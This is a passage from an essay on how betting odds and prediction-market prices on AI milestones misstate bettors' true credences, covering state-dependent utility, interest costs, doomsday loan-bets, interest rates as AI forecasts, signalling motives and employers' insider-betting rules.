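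Tsakas illustrates how large the error can be with a case that goes back to letters between the theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent to an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. On the simple reading, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. But money means far more to her if she can spend it with him, so her real credence in his recovery could be 10%, in which case m is 81. This could be true even if her savings were the same in both outcomes, so wealth that doesn't depend on the outcome does not guarantee that m = 1.

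Savage conceded in the letters that "the problem is serious", but he was willing to accept it until someone found a better approach. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, explains why some theorists have not worried about it. If the aim is to predict a person's bets, any pair of probability and value that fits her past bets will do. But an investor who consults a property expert about house prices needs to know what the expert believes, and the same goes for anyone who consults AI researchers about milestones.

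### Betting on intermediate benchmarks

One reply is to bet on events that hardly affect anyone's wealth. A model's score on a set of mathematics problems won't put many people out of work, and several of Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones were of this kind. If we consider only the benchmark's own effect, m should be close to 1.

A benchmark is useful because its result is evidence about the larger change, but that link also gives the benchmark some of the larger change's m. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI may transform the economy, and that a dollar would then be worth a fifth as much to her. She gives the transformation a 60% chance if a model passes the benchmark and a 30% chance if none does. On average, a dollar is worth 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 to her if a model passes and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76 if none does. For the benchmark, m is therefore 0.52/0.76, or 0.68. At a credence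 of 0.50 in the benchmark, she pays 0.41.

That is 9 points too low, against 33 for a direct bet on the transformation at the same credence, so the reply helps considerably. The error shrinks further if the benchmark is less closely tied to the transformation. If the chance of transformation is 42% when the benchmark is reached and 40% when it isn't, instead of 60% and 30%, her price is 0.49. But then her honest probability for the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether the economy will change. To learn that, we would also need her probability of transformation given each result, and a direct bet on the transformation has the original problem.

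### Measuring the exposure

An observer who knows m can solve the formula for the credence:

p = q / (q + m(1 − q)).

Suppose the most a researcher would pay for a contract worth $1 if the milestone arrives is $0.167, and let m be the value to her of an extra dollar if it arrives, divided by its value if it doesn't. If m is 0.2, her credence is 0.50. If m is 0.1, her credence is 0.67, and if m is 0.4, it is 0.33. Expecting an observer to estimate m within a factor of two is optimistic, because m depends on the researcher's risk aversion and her wealth in both outcomes, including shares she may not be able to value herself. If the milestone would make her five times richer, m is 0.2 at a relative risk aversion of 1 but 0.04 at a relative risk aversion of 2, which raises the implied credence from 0.50 to 0.83.

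The correction is more useful for changes over time. If m stays fixed, it cancels when the observer divides the odds implied by a later price by those implied by an earlier one. A price rise from 0.167 to 0.25 raises the implied odds from 0.20 to 0.33, so the researcher's own odds have risen by a factor of 1.67 whatever m is. But m is unlikely to stay fixed for long if the researcher holds shares, since a stock market listing alone can multiply her wealth.

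Economists have also designed procedures that do not need a balance sheet. Tsakas describes one by Jean-Yves Jaffray and Edi Karni that first measures the hidden payments a person would receive in each outcome and then measures her beliefs. It takes many questions, and it doesn't work for the wife, whose reason for valuing money differently is not a payment. Other procedures by Karni and Jaffray approach the true credence only as the rewards grow without limit, so the experimenter must either spend very large sums or rely on answers about hypothetical rewards.

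Tsakas's own remedy is to ask about a proxy in which the person has no stake once she knows whether the milestone arrived. For the household robot, the experimenter could tell a researcher that someone has predicted it will arrive by 2030. The prediction has a 50% chance of coming from an informed engineer and a 50% chance of being worthless noise. The researcher then bets on whether the prediction came from the engineer. The experimenter cancels one set of these bets if the robot fails to arrive and the other set if it does. Within each set a dollar has only one value, so m drops out.

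Suppose her prices put the chance that the engineer made the prediction at 0.60 if the robot arrives and 0.40 if it does not. The overall chance is 0.50, halfway between the two, so she must now think the robot has a 50% chance of arriving. The chance that it arrives and the prediction was noise is 0.50 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20. Dividing by the 0.50 chance of noise gives 0.40, her credence without the prediction.

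The arithmetic is sensitive to small errors. If she says 0.62 instead of 0.60, the answer falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and it would be even less stable with a less informative engineer. She must also believe the 50% figure. But the method doesn't require knowing her shares, salary or feelings about the milestone, so it is more promising than a direct correction for most researchers. It fails for someone with m = 0, who has no reason to answer carefully about the outcome in which money is useless.

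### Hanson's insurance game

The economist Robin Hanson proposed to measure what he calls an objective probability rather than personal credence. When people start from the same publicly known probabilities, called a common prior, and later learn different things, the objective probability is that prior updated on what each person has learned. For most purposes, this is what an observer wants.

His method has two stages. First, before anyone learns anything relevant, the participants play an insurance game. If they reach an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice, they will then value lottery tickets equally in every outcome and act as if they held the common prior. In the second stage, a scoring rule pays them in lottery tickets for their probabilities, which gives them a reason to report the common prior updated on what they have learned.

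Once the researcher has insured herself by trading freely at 0.30, she bets as if her credence were 0.30, whatever it really is. If she later finds evidence that is twice as likely if the robot will arrive as if it won't, her betting odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, and her price rises to 0.46. That price combines the market's 0.30 with her new evidence, and her original exposure no longer affects it.

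The game would have to start before the players knew anything relevant to the milestone, but AI researchers have been learning about AI for years. They also seem to lack a common prior, as the crash bet suggested. The game might work for a robotics company that enrolled its engineers before a new project began and took the prior from its record on earlier projects. It still wouldn't work for anyone in Kokotajlo's position, because if a prize is worthless after the milestone, so is a lottery ticket for it.

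## Long waits, locked-up money and bets paid in advance

A bet on an AI milestone in 2030 or 2040 takes years to settle. If both sides hand over their stakes at the start, they give up whatever that money could have earned elsewhere. This cost creates a gap between buying and selling prices, even for people who are risk neutral, are not loss averse and value a dollar equally whether or not the milestone is reached.

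### The cost of waiting

Suppose a bettor could earn a return of r a year elsewhere during the T years of the bet. Each dollar would grow to R = (1 + r)^T dollars. A buyer who pays q for a contract gives up qR by the settlement date, in exchange for a probability p of receiving $1. She breaks even when p = qR, so

highest buying price = p / R.

A seller puts up 1 − q and receives $1 with probability 1 − p, so

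lowest selling price = 1 − (1 − p) / R.

A researcher who gives the household robot a 50% chance and could earn 5% a year elsewhere has an R of 1.22 on a four-year bet, so she buys at 0.41 or below and sells at 0.59 or above. On a fourteen-year bet, R is 1.98 and she will pay at most 0.25. The table shows the range of prices at which she won't bet, assuming a 5% return.

| Credence | One year | Four years | Fourteen years |
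|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% to 14% | 8% to 26% | 5% to 55% |
| 50% | 48% to 52% | 41% to 59% | 25% to 75% |
| 90% | 86% to 90% | 74% to 92% | 45% to 95% |

The range is 1 − 1/R wide whatever her credence, or 18 cents over four years and 49 cents over fourteen. For an unlikely event, most of the range lies above the credence, because the seller has to lock up most of the dollar to win a small part of it. Even someone certain that an event won't happen will bet against it only at a price of at least 1 − 1/R, which is 4.8 cents at 5% over one year. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* reports that early in the 2024 US election, contracts on candidates with no chance of winning could trade at 4 or 5 cents, because a savings account paid about as much as betting against them. Over four years the minimum is 18 cents, so a few enthusiasts could keep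 the price of a 2030 milestone at 15 cents while everyone else thought it impossible and had no financial reason to sell.

Many private bets avoid this cost because nobody hands over money until the end. The gain and the loss both arrive in T years, so both are divided by R and the break-even probability stays the same. But the time spent agreeing terms still comes at the start, so it counts R times as much relative to the eventual winnings. For the earlier researcher, whose time cost $300 on a $1,000 payout, a four-year wait raises the advantage she needs from 30 points to 36.

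A promise also brings the risk that the loser won't pay. Let d be the chance that the other side defaults after losing. A buyer who would pay her own debt then accepts odds of up to (1 − d) × p / (1 − p) instead of p / (1 − p). At a credence of 0.50 and d = 0.2, she buys at 0.44 or below and, by the same reasoning, sells at 0.56 or above. Locking up the money for four years at 5% affects her prices about as much as a 30% chance of default. Two people who each think the other is less likely than that to default would therefore do better to rely on a promise than to lock up their money.

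### Long-dated contracts on prediction markets

Prediction markets require both sides to pay in full when they trade. In *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, Antweiler showed with a mathematical model that this reduces trading and biases the price, because the two sides have different amounts at risk. At a price of 0.20, a buyer with a credence of 0.22 expects to gain 2 cents on 20, or 10%, while a seller with a credence of 0.18 expects to gain 2 cents on 80, or 2.5%. If a savings account pays 5% over the same period, only the buyer trades, and the price drifts up. At high prices the sellers have less at risk, and the price drifts down. Prices of long-dated contracts should therefore be too close to 50%.

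Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were too close to 0.50 in about 513,000 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange for contracts on sport, politics and other events. Contracts priced at 0.20 paid out 15.3% of the time and those priced at 0.80 paid out 87.4% of the time, biases of 4.7 and 7.4 percentage points. In political markets the biases were 9.1 and 12.8 points. Prices were further off when more than 100 days remained.

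Ordinary interest explains only part of this. The markets ran for 205 days on average, and at 5% annual interest a wait that long opens a gap of less than 3 cents between buying and selling prices. Page and Clemen tested this by buying every contract above 0.50 and selling every one below it in the later half of their data. The strategy returned 9.55% on average, and traders would have had to discount the future at 25% a year for the profit to disappear. The bias remained even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen suggest that traders may be impatient because they want the money back to gamble with again, or because skilled traders can earn more on a string of short bets.

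Newer exchanges show a similar bias. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets. Prices were close to the true frequencies in the last hour before settlement, but a 70-cent contract with more than a month to run corresponded to a probability of about 75%. On average, Le corrects the prices of such contracts by raising the odds to the power 1.32, which turns a price of 0.10 into a probability of about 5%. But the power was 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment, and Le had no category for AI, so applying the average to an AI milestone would be guesswork. Waiting is only one possible cause of the bias. Le suspects that in politics, large bets by confident partisans on both sides cancel out and keep the price near the middle.

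Distant events are harder to predict, and bets on them take longer to pay out, so the two effects are difficult to separate in real markets. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, separated them with simulated traders. Each market had ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2, five told to have a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. Every trader had $10,000 and saw 200 random draws from an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and could put leftover cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one expected to pay 10%. The event settled after either four days or two years, and contracts paid either 4% interest or none. Maresca ran 100 markets for each of the four combinations.

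| | Four days | Two years | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price, in points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the pricing error, and interest removed about 83% of that. Maresca had extended Antweiler's model to these conditions and expected a bias of about 6 points, with a 5% event trading at 11 cents. Maresca compares the result with a range of 4.7 to 10.9 points from Page and Clemen's data. The upper figure is doubtful because 10.9% is also the share of political contracts priced at 0.20 that paid out in their study, and the bias for those contracts was 9.1 points.

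The simulation shows that interest can draw money into long contracts. It is much weaker evidence about how far a wait would distort the prices of AI researchers:

- The traders nearly agreed with each other. With 200 draws from a 5% event, their samples typically differed from the truth by about 1.5 points, whereas people who bet on AI can differ by 50.
- Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk after a pilot, because they put almost everything into the outside investments. Cautious researchers are the ones whose prices a long wait should distort most.
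- The traders had no jobs, rent or shares in AI companies, and the only effort the bet cost them was generating text.
- They seem to have partly ignored the cost of waiting. Someone who sells a 5% contract at 8 cents puts up 92 cents and expects 95 back after two years, a gain of 3%, when the safe asset paid 8%. An average error below 3 points implies that many final prices were no higher than that.

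### Paying for the wait, or cutting it short

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. By early 2026 Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. Suppose the researcher with a credence of 0.50 buys a four-year contract, the price doesn't change, and she leaves the interest to accumulate at 4%. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, her no-bet range shrinks from 0.41–0.59 to 0.48–0.52. If she expects 10% a year from a stock fund instead, the range shrinks only from 0.34–0.66 to 0.39–0.61. The exchanges calculate interest on the current value of a position, so a trader who buys $500 of contracts and sees the price halve then earns interest on $250.

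Antweiler proposes that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio. Two private bettors can do the same by putting their stakes into an index fund and giving the winner all the units. The stakes then grow by R inside the bet, so R cancels out and a risk-neutral buyer pays up to p. But because the winner receives fund units instead of dollars, the price is ambiguous if the milestone moves the stock market, just as it is for a bet paid in company shares.

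Besides the two-year contracts in his offer with Barnett, Besiroglu proposed a way to settle a long bet early. In *Tamay's Shortform* (Tamay, 2022), he suggested that two people bet on a distant event and, after five years, each privately tell a trusted intermediary their current odds. The intermediary announces both at once. Either bettor can then end the bet, with a payment based on how far the average of the two reported odds has moved from the original odds. To keep the reports honest, each bettor must accept a further bet at the odds they reported.

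Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a price of 0.40 for a contract with a payout of $1,000. Five years later the buyer reports a probability of 0.70 and the seller 0.50. The average is 0.60, so the seller pays the buyer $200. If the buyer exaggerates and reports 0.99, the average rises to 0.745 and she collects $345. The seller can then make her buy a new contract at 0.99, though she thinks it is worth 0.70. If the new contract has a payout of $500, she expects to lose $145 on it, which cancels her gain from exaggerating. To deter exaggeration, the further bet has to be at least half the size of the original, and somewhat larger if she discounts losses that are years away. Besiroglu wrote that it should be fairly large but didn't give a figure.

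One commenter thought the scheme would fail because two people who disagree about an untestable question have no reason to converge, and recommended betting on events that would happen sooner. Another, MichaelStJules, pointed out that the bet can pay out even when nobody has learned anything. If the buyer's credence stays at 0.80 and the seller's at 0.35, the average is 0.575 and the buyer collects $175. Besiroglu answered that the person with the more favourable odds expects to gain in any bet.

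Early settlement makes people more willing to bet, but an observer learns less from the original price about each person's credence in the milestone. A buyer who expects to settle after five years is buying the average of her own and her opponent's credences at that time. If her credence is 0.80 and she expects his to stay at 0.35, the contract is worth 0.575 to her at settlement, and she won't pay 0.80 for it however patient she is.

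The Long Now Foundation has run Long Bets, a registry of long-term bets, since 2002. Both parties stake the same amount, at least $200 each, for at least two years. The winner chooses a charity, which receives both stakes and half of the earnings on them, and the foundation keeps the other half of the earnings. One of the bets, for $20,000, is on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation.

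Consider someone who would otherwise invest her stake and donate it later, with each dollar growing to R dollars by the time the bet is settled. If she wins and the foundation earns the same return, her charity gets the two dollars staked plus half their growth, or 1 + R dollars. She should therefore bet only if her chance of winning is at least R / (1 + R). At 7% a year, that is 53% for a two-year bet, 66% for ten years and 75% for sixteen. A researcher who gives a ten-year milestone a probability between 34% and 66% has no reason to take either side. The range is wider if the foundation invests cautiously. If the stakes earn 3% when she could earn 7%, she needs an 84% chance of winning a ten-year bet, and beyond about thirteen years she shouldn't bet even if she is certain of winning. She loses less if she also values her opponent's charity, but that makes the odds she accepts harder to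 interpret.

### Doomsday bets as loans

Someone who makes an ordinary bet that AI will kill everyone cannot collect if they win. The doubter can solve this by paying first and asking for a larger repayment if the world survives, which makes the bet work like a loan. The economist Bryan Caplan made an "end-of-the-world bet" of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Vasco Grilo modeled his own bet on it in 2024.

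In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he names, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. The repayment is double the original sum in real terms after about 3.67 years, a return of 2^(1/3.67) − 1, or about 21% a year above inflation.

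Grilo compared this with a global stock fund, which he expected to return 5% a year after inflation. Over 3.67 years, €10,000 in the fund would grow to about €12,000. He therefore needed at least a 60% chance of getting the €20,000. A borrower who also discounts at 5% has the opposite threshold. He gains €10,000 now and expects to repay (1 − x) × €20,000, where x is his probability of never having to repay. He breaks even when

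x = 1 − R / 2,

which is 40%. Colbourn wrote in the comments that he was about 50% on not having to pay the money back.

The chance of catastrophe above which Colbourn should take the bet depends heavily on R. It is 40% on the simple reading, but 29% if he could earn 10% a year after inflation. At 21% a year it is zero, because he could invest the money and repay the loan from the proceeds. Colbourn said he expected his investments to more than double over the period. Someone with that expectation should take the bet even if he thinks extinction is impossible, so accepting it puts no lower limit on his credence.

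#### Why not borrow from a bank?

Several commenters argued that Colbourn could have borrowed more cheaply. At 10% interest, a €10,000 loan would cost about €14,200 to repay in 2028. Extinction would cancel that debt as well, so the bank loan is better for him unless he is certain of extinction. An observer therefore can't infer anything about the probability of extinction from his choice of the bet over the loan. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that the crypto-backed loans available to him had interest rates of about 10%, which could rise to 15%. He also said his main motive was to signal his concern.

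Grilo thought the objection wasn't enough reason to refuse the bet. He argued that a person who likes the bet but has found a cheaper loan should take the loan, keep borrowing until the terms become as bad as the bet's, and then take the bet too. The argument is sound for someone who wants as much money as possible now. It also means that a doomsday bet measures the bettor's access to credit. A researcher with a good salary and a mortgage offer should refuse 21% real interest even if she thinks extinction by 2028 is 80% likely.

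#### Will the borrower repay?

Grilo's side of the bet is also weak evidence of how likely he thought extinction was. For the bet to be worthwhile to him, the chance that the world survives multiplied by the chance that Colbourn pays must be at least 60%. Grilo expected to receive 90% of the money. He put extinction risk at about one in ten million a year, but someone with the same trust in Colbourn could have made the same bet while believing the chance of extinction was as high as 34%.

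The borrower's beliefs also make him a poor credit risk. A commenter pointed out that if the world is very likely to end, it is rational to spend everything on preventing that and deal with the broken promise in the unlikely case of survival. Colbourn rejected this, saying that burning the commons for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo was reassured because he thought the world would probably look much the same in 2028, so Colbourn would not be much more worried than before.

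Security for the debt would protect the lender but defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn had to set aside €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. Yudkowsky made this argument about similar offers. A house might work better as security because the owner can keep living in it, but one commenter had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract. Lenders therefore have to rely on trust, and they will lend only to people who care about their reputations.

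### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Colbourn wanted money now because he thought he might not be alive to repay it. If most savers agreed with him, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea in an argument about AI timelines, first in a forum post that used rates from the end of 2022 and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

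They start from a standard formula of economics, the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth rate,

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, and θ is how much they want to smooth their spending over time. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save this year, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then have to offer savers a higher rate. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some forecasters think AI could bring gives 31%. Extinction risk works through ρ. If all savers gave extinction the 40% chance over 3.67 years that makes the Colbourn bet break even, ρ would rise by about 14 points and the real rate would be near 17%.

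Actual rates were far lower. Ten-year and thirty-year US bonds both had a real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a fifty-year bond with a real rate of −2.4% in 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets "are decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years. Either AI will take longer, or the markets are wrong and anyone with short timelines can profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that, if the markets were wrong, such trades could make at least $1 trillion in the US bond market alone.

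The data on growth support the first half of the theory. Across the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates have tended to be followed by higher growth over the next ten to twenty years, although the periods overlap and only about 35 years of data exist. There is no agreed measure of how extinction risk has changed, so Chow and colleagues rely on indirect evidence from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A reader objected that people facing a shared catastrophe might instead plan for the outcomes in which they survive, because their plans matter only in those.

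If savers came to expect explosive growth and the real rate rose to 31%, R over four years would be 2.9, and a buyer with a credence of 0.50 in a four-year milestone would pay at most 0.17. Prices on long contracts that pay no interest could therefore fall because more people had come to expect fast AI progress.

Economists have since disputed whether rates should rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on what kind of growth AI brings. If AI mostly brings new products, such as treatments for ageing, people might save more to buy them. A stronger challenge is Maresca's model of an economy in which AI automates most labour, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe assets falls to near zero, while the extra return on stocks rises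 from 6% to over 20%. Similar models get this result when the gains go to people who own shares, while savers who hold safe bonds expect to be worse off. But another model, in which households compete to own wealth before AI arrives, puts one-year rates at 10% to 16%. Whether rates rise or fall depends on who gains from AI and what they can do about it beforehand.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied bond yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the July 2026 version, which covers releases from November 2022 to December 2025, long-term US yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted an earlier date for general AI. In the paper's simplest economic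 model, the average release corresponds to a fall of either 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth or 0.098 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

News of faster AI progress seems unlikely to make investors expect less growth or less danger, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. Besides the one about bondholders, they suggest that AI profits may go to rich households that save a lot, or that AI may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, though the data can't show which explanation is right.

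Even the fall in yields may depend on which releases are counted. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), reproduced the fall using an earlier version of their work, but found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When open and closed models were both included, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero. The economics was still unsettled in March 2026, when Halperin discussed in an interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates.

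Low real interest rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect explosive, widely shared growth within a few years, because even in the critics' models, rates stay low only if the gains are unequal. They are weak evidence against a researcher's short timelines, because she may know something that bondholders don't, and the profit from betting against them could take years to arrive. She could test her own conviction by borrowing at those rates for longer than she expects the world to stay normal, but her choice would also depend on her salary, debts and dislike of risk.

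## Signalling, reputation and other motives for betting

Greg Colbourn bet with Vasco Grilo mainly to show how worried he was about AI. He accepted €10,000 on terms that several readers thought worse than a loan. A wish to be seen betting is unrelated to how likely an event is, but it changes the odds a person accepts, as do the pleasure of gambling, the fear of being wrong in public and an employer's rules.

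### A motive as a sum of money

Let v be the sum of money that would be worth as much to a person as the act of betting itself, apart from anything she wins or loses. It is positive if she wants to bet for its own sake and negative if she would rather avoid it. A buyer expects to gain (p − q)S from the contract and v from betting, so she breaks even when the two add up to zero:

highest buying price = p + v/S.

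By the same steps, a seller's lowest price is p − v/S. The cost of agreeing terms counts as a negative v.

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.40 in the household robot, and showing that she means it is worth $200 to her. She will pay up to $0.60 per dollar of payout on a $1,000 contract, which is 20 points above her credence, and up to $0.42 on a $10,000 contract. She will buy a $100 contract at any price, because the signal alone is worth more to her than the payout. Small stakes are the usual remedy for risk aversion, but they increase the distortion from any motive whose value doesn't depend on the stakes.

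| Motive | Sign of v | Side of the bet it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Showing conviction | positive | the side she has argued for |
| Advocacy | positive | the side that helps her cause |
| Enjoyment of betting | positive | either |
| Approval from a community that likes bets | positive | either |
| Fear of public error | negative | either, but mostly the less likely side |
| Dislike of gambling | negative | either |
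| Employer's rules | negative | either |

Suppose two people each assign a probability of 0.40 to an event and can bet on a contract that pays $1,000 if it happens. One enjoys betting and values it at $100 (v = $100), so she buys at up to 0.50 and sells at anything above 0.30. Between those prices she will take either side. The other dislikes gambling to the same degree, so he buys only at 0.30 or below and sells only at 0.50 or above. An observer who asks either of them for both prices can recover the 0.40 by taking the midpoint.

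Advocacy is harder to detect. Suppose a campaigner's credence in the milestone is 0.40, and she gains $100 worth of attention by betting on it and loses $100 worth by betting against it. She buys at any price below 0.50 and sells at any price above it. An experimenter would find a single switching price at 0.50 and could not tell from her choices that it was ten points too high.

### What bettors have said about their motives

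In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn wrote that "the major motivation is signalling". He had hoped to bet against someone who wanted faster AI development, because betting against someone who already took the danger seriously sent a weaker signal. He thought a smaller sum would have had less impact, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a similar bet. He had offered to bet up to $250,000. He would count it as a win if the attention led even one more person to share his concern.

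The publicity alone can explain why he took the bet. A borrower who could earn 5% a year above inflation and placed no value on the publicity would break even at a 40% chance of never having to repay. If the publicity is worth €2,000 to him, the threshold falls to 28%, and if it is worth €5,000, to 10%. At about €6,700 the threshold reaches zero, so he should take the money even if he is sure the world will survive. That does not seem a high value for someone willing to risk $250,000 to make the same point.

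Colbourn's altruism also made Grilo more willing to lend. Grilo wrote that it made him more confident of repayment, and Colbourn said that he valued his public reputation above the sums at stake. Grilo planned to give the proceeds to animal welfare charities. It also helped that the first payment went to an organisation, because it felt like a large donation and was easier to justify to his family.

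Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 side of the Barnett and Besiroglu offer for a reason like Colbourn's, to show that he was serious, and said the money would not change much about how he lived. He first proposed to risk $3,000 against $1,000, then halved both sums because someone else had also taken a bet. At those odds, someone betting only for money needed a credence of at least 75%. At the smaller stakes, 65% was enough if showing his seriousness was worth $200 to him, and 50% if it was worth $500. If this motive was worth the same to him at both stakes, halving the sums doubled its effect on the credence he needed, which made the bet weaker evidence of what he believed.

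Barnett had the opposite worry. In a later comment he wrote that people might use the bet to say he had been deeply wrong, and that his credibility would "blow up" if he lost. This motive depends on the result, so it needs a small extension. If winning improves a bettor's reputation by an amount worth G dollars and losing damages it by L dollars, then

v = pG − (1 − p)L,

where p is the credence in winning. If Barnett's credence in winning the 2030 bet was 0.40, he expected to gain $300 in money. If a public defeat would have cost him the equivalent of $500, and a win would have earned him nothing beyond the stakes, v was −0.6 × $500, or −$300, and the bet was worthless to him. He made it anyway, so either he feared defeat less than that at the time or he got something else out of betting. The offer itself suggests what that was. He and Besiroglu wrote that they wanted to counterbalance a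 post that might push the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, into something hasty.

One reader told Barnett not to worry about his credibility, because making a bet is "virtuous" and few people had been willing to take it. Such approval is common on LessWrong, where a moderator moved the offer to the front page out of excitement about bets on AI timelines. Another reader complained that this was unfair, because people with long timelines can offer bets from a calm position and look like careful thinkers, while people who raise the alarm look desperate.

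The complaint has some merit, because a proposer can earn the approval even if nobody accepts. Suppose a proposer offers to buy a contract with a $1,000 payout and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will sell. She is certain to get approval worth v but gets the expected gain on the contract only if someone sells, so her limit becomes p + v/(0.1 × S). Approval worth $20 now raises that limit by 20 points. The terms of an offer that nobody took are therefore weaker evidence of the proposer's credence than the terms of a bet.

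### Staking only a reputation

Some people who expect disaster from AI conclude that no financial bet suits them. Strange Loop Canon's *If you think the world will end because of AI* suggests that they stake their reputation and time instead, by making a specific prediction that would raise their standing if it came true. The essay calls this a "low-cost call option on your reputation". A call option is a contract that pays its holder if a price rises and loses them only a small fee if it doesn't.

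Predictions with no money at stake are flawed evidence of a researcher's probability, because they can be worth making even when the researcher thinks they are unlikely to come true. If a correct prediction gains the researcher G in credit and a wrong one loses them L, the prediction is worth making when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when their probability p is greater than L/(G + L). If G is ten times L, that threshold is just over 9%. A person who forecasts that a milestone will arrive by 2030 is in effect betting at such odds, but nobody else can see what they are, whereas the stakes of a money bet are at least visible.

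### Whether signalling spoils the evidence

Several readers thought that Colbourn's bet made betting in general less informative. One thought it slightly bad for people to publicly make bets that lose money on average, present them as plain statements of belief, and hope to recover the loss through publicity for their cause. This reader's example was the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which he later conceded. The same reader worried about prediction markets with little trading, where one motivated person can set the price. Another agreed that using bets to send messages makes them less informative about what people think.

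Colbourn answered that he did not expect to lose money, given the returns he hoped for and what he saw as an even chance of never having to repay. His critic gave him some credit for making the bet so publicly. Colbourn had also stated his motive, so readers could take it into account, which they could not do with a bettor who kept his motive private.

A better defence is that a bet costs less to a person who believes in it. Suppose that buying a contract at 0.30 with a payout of $10,000 would bring publicity worth $1,000. A buyer with a credence of 0.25 loses $500 on the contract on average, and one with a credence of 0.05 loses $2,500. The publicity covers the first loss and not the second. Anyone who buys must have a credence of at least

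q − v/S,

which is 0.20 here. So an observer who can put a ceiling on v still learns something. If the payout were $1,000, the same publicity would cover any loss, and the purchase would reveal nothing.

On this reasoning, Colbourn was right to think that a larger bet is more convincing, as long as the publicity grows more slowly than the stake. Few people would promise €20,000 for a cause they did not believe in, so his bet is good evidence that he was serious, but it is poor evidence that his probability of extinction was 50% rather than 20%.

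The same reasoning applies to people who don't bet. One reader asked whether the small number of takers for Barnett and Besiroglu's terms revealed a difference between "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". It may have, but suppose a person has a 60% credence in two or more milestones by 2026 and would pay $150 to avoid the bother and publicity of a bet with a $1,000 payout. She should stake at most $600 − $150, or $450, so she should refuse even odds, which would require a $500 stake.

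### Employers' rules

The researchers with the best information about AI milestones often work for the companies that will reach them, and their employers have begun to restrict betting. In December 2025, The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* described a handful of Polymarket accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Bets on that release came to nearly $10 million in a week, according to a companion article, *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*. At the time, Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026 at 11% to 15%. OpenAI would decide whether to make that announcement, and some of its staff would know in advance.

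OpenAI then updated its policy to ban staff from betting on confidential information and dismissed an employee for doing so. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a *Wired* report in which a spokesperson says the policy forbids using confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". The word "including" suggests that the policy also covers other ways to gain, such as a private wager with a colleague. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported in March that few of the more than 100 firms it had asked had explicit rules, and that Google did not comment.

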